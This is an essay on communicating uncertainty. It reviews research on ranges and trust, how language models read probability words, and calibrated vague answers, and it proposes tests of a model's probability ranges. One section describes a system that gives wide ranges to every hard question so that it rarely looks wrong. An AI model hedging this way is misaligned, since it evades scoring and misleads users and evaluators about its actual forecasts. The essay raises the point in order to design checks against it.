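People who communicate science often worry that admitting uncertainty will make others trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, some participants read only an estimate, for instance that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

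On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the drop with the sentence was statistically significant. Across four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the sentence reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. In a test on the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate did not noticeably reduce trust in either the number or the statisticians.

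Two details matter for AI reports. In the third experiment, a range on its own significantly reduced trust in the number, but a range with a central estimate did not. In the second experiment, people thought the number about equally uncertain whether the range was half as wide as the original or twice as wide. They noticed the range but seem to have learned little from its width, because they had nothing to compare it with. If readers treat a model's ranges the same way, they may learn little from even an honest width unless the report explains it.

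These ranges were for measured quantities and came from official sources. A range of 10% to 60% for the probability of a future event is harder to interpret, and people may react differently when it comes from a chatbot.

Readers can also misunderstand probabilities expressed in words. Friedman and colleagues recount that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". He took this to mean that the odds were good.

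Language models use such words much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probabilities they attach to 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions as people do and gave probabilities close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the others, they gave higher probabilities than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people.

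A model may therefore call a side effect "unlikely" when the probability it assigns is higher than a patient would take the word to mean. The researchers found only weak evidence that this gap is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely". They also asked about the words in isolation, and a model may use them differently when it answers a real question.

They then gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and separately asked what number that word meant. The best model, GPT-5.5, was off from the original number by 4.5 points on average. Four small models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

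Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, found that hedging in five commercial models varied greatly with the subject and the conversation, with calibration errors of up to 44%. They argue that models should imitate more of the ways people express uncertainty. For instance, people take "50%" as approximate and "52%" as exact, so a model that writes "52%" when it is guessing gives a false impression of care.

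People sometimes hedge for reasons unrelated to evidence. Ulmer and colleagues review research that found speakers hedge more when talking to a superior, and listeners take "possible" to mean something more likely when the outcome is deafness than when it is insomnia. If a model copied these habits, its hedges would be harder to interpret. Stating how far an estimate could move with new evidence avoids the false precision of "52%", because someone who reads "32%, give or take 25 points after a phone call" is unlikely to think the 2 matters much.

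### Saying something less specific

When a system isn't sure of an answer, it can make a weaker claim. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, automate this for factual questions:

1. A model answers the same question 100 times, and a second model groups answers that mean the same thing.
2. Starting from the most common answer, the second model adds similar ones to form larger and larger sets.
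3. For each set, it writes a claim that fits the answers inside the set and excludes the others.
4. Questions with known answers show how large the sets must be for a chosen share of the claims to be true.

A model that wavers between Los Angeles and New York when asked for the largest US city might say that it is on the coast. In one test question, the model wrongly gave the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman as Kyiv, but a vaguer answer, "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", was correct.

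On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, a small Llama model made more true claims this way than the much larger GPT-4o did with ordinary answers. It also did far better than when it declined to answer the questions it was least sure of. However, the researchers graded a vague answer as correct if it was consistent with the right one, so the small model had an easier task than GPT-4o. By a separate measure, the claims became steadily less informative as they became more reliable.

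This method has an advantage over a range of probabilities because each claim is either true or false. It has the same weakness as a coverage test, since a vague enough claim will always pass. The weaker claim's usefulness depends on the reader. Knowing the country of Litman's birth may be enough for a quiz, but "by the end of the year" doesn't help someone choosing a date in June. The guarantee applies to the average over questions like those used for calibration, not to each answer.

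### Checking a range that nobody scores

A system that gives "10% to 60%" for every difficult question will rarely look wrong. Its developers may unintentionally encourage this if users complain about confident mistakes but never about wide ranges. ODNI tells intelligence analysts not to avoid difficult judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", but NIU describes a default to "moderate" confidence, which suggests that many still do. The simplest protection is to require a single number along with the range and to score the number. For a system with an imprecise credence, this number is only the one it would act on if it had to choose, but the system can no longer use the range to avoid forecasting.

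The range itself needs other checks, such as whether it fits the system's answers to related questions. If the ferry has a 10% to 60% chance of running by 1 June, neither end of the range can be lower for 1 July. The developers can also ask how likely it is that the part has arrived. If the system answers 30% to 50%, its range for the ferry should be 25% to 35%, because it gave the ferry a 60% chance if the part has arrived and a 10% chance if it hasn't. The original range was therefore too wide. A system could pass most such checks by answering "0% to 100%" to everything, but it would fail this one because its own figures of 60% and 10% rule out anything outside those limits.

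The developers can also supply the missing evidence. If they add a message from the shipyard saying the part has arrived, the range should narrow to about 60%. If they instead add an equally long message about the island's beaches, the range should not change. If the range stays wide after the first message or narrows after the second, it did not come from ignorance about the part.

Good evidence doesn't always narrow a range, so the developers should run this check with evidence that plainly settles something, as the shipyard's message does. Dilation and belief inertia are exceptions, and Lyon describes a more ordinary one. Your range for drawing a blue ball from the urn of black, red and blue balls starts at 0 to 0.7. A friend tells you that between 30 and 60 of the 100 balls are blue, which narrows your range to 0.3 to 0.6. Then a more trustworthy friend convinces you that the first was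 lying, and your range widens again.

The system can also explain where the ends of its range come from. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask climate scientists to note the factors that determine a range's outer bounds, and ODNI similarly asks analysts to name developments that would change how uncertain they are. For the ferry, the system could say that 60% assumes the part has arrived and 10% assumes it hasn't. The visitor can then see that the two ends aren't arbitrary, and she knows to ask the shipyard whether the part has arrived.

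A model's explanation can be plausible but have nothing to do with its answer, or it can make the answer worse. When Petridis and colleagues asked models to explain their numbers, most became more consistent, but in several trials one small model estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt instead of what probability "almost certain" or "certain" expresses. So the developers should also test the stated grounds. In a fresh conversation, they can tell the system that the part has arrived and ask about the ferry. If it says 35%, the part was not the reason for the 60%.
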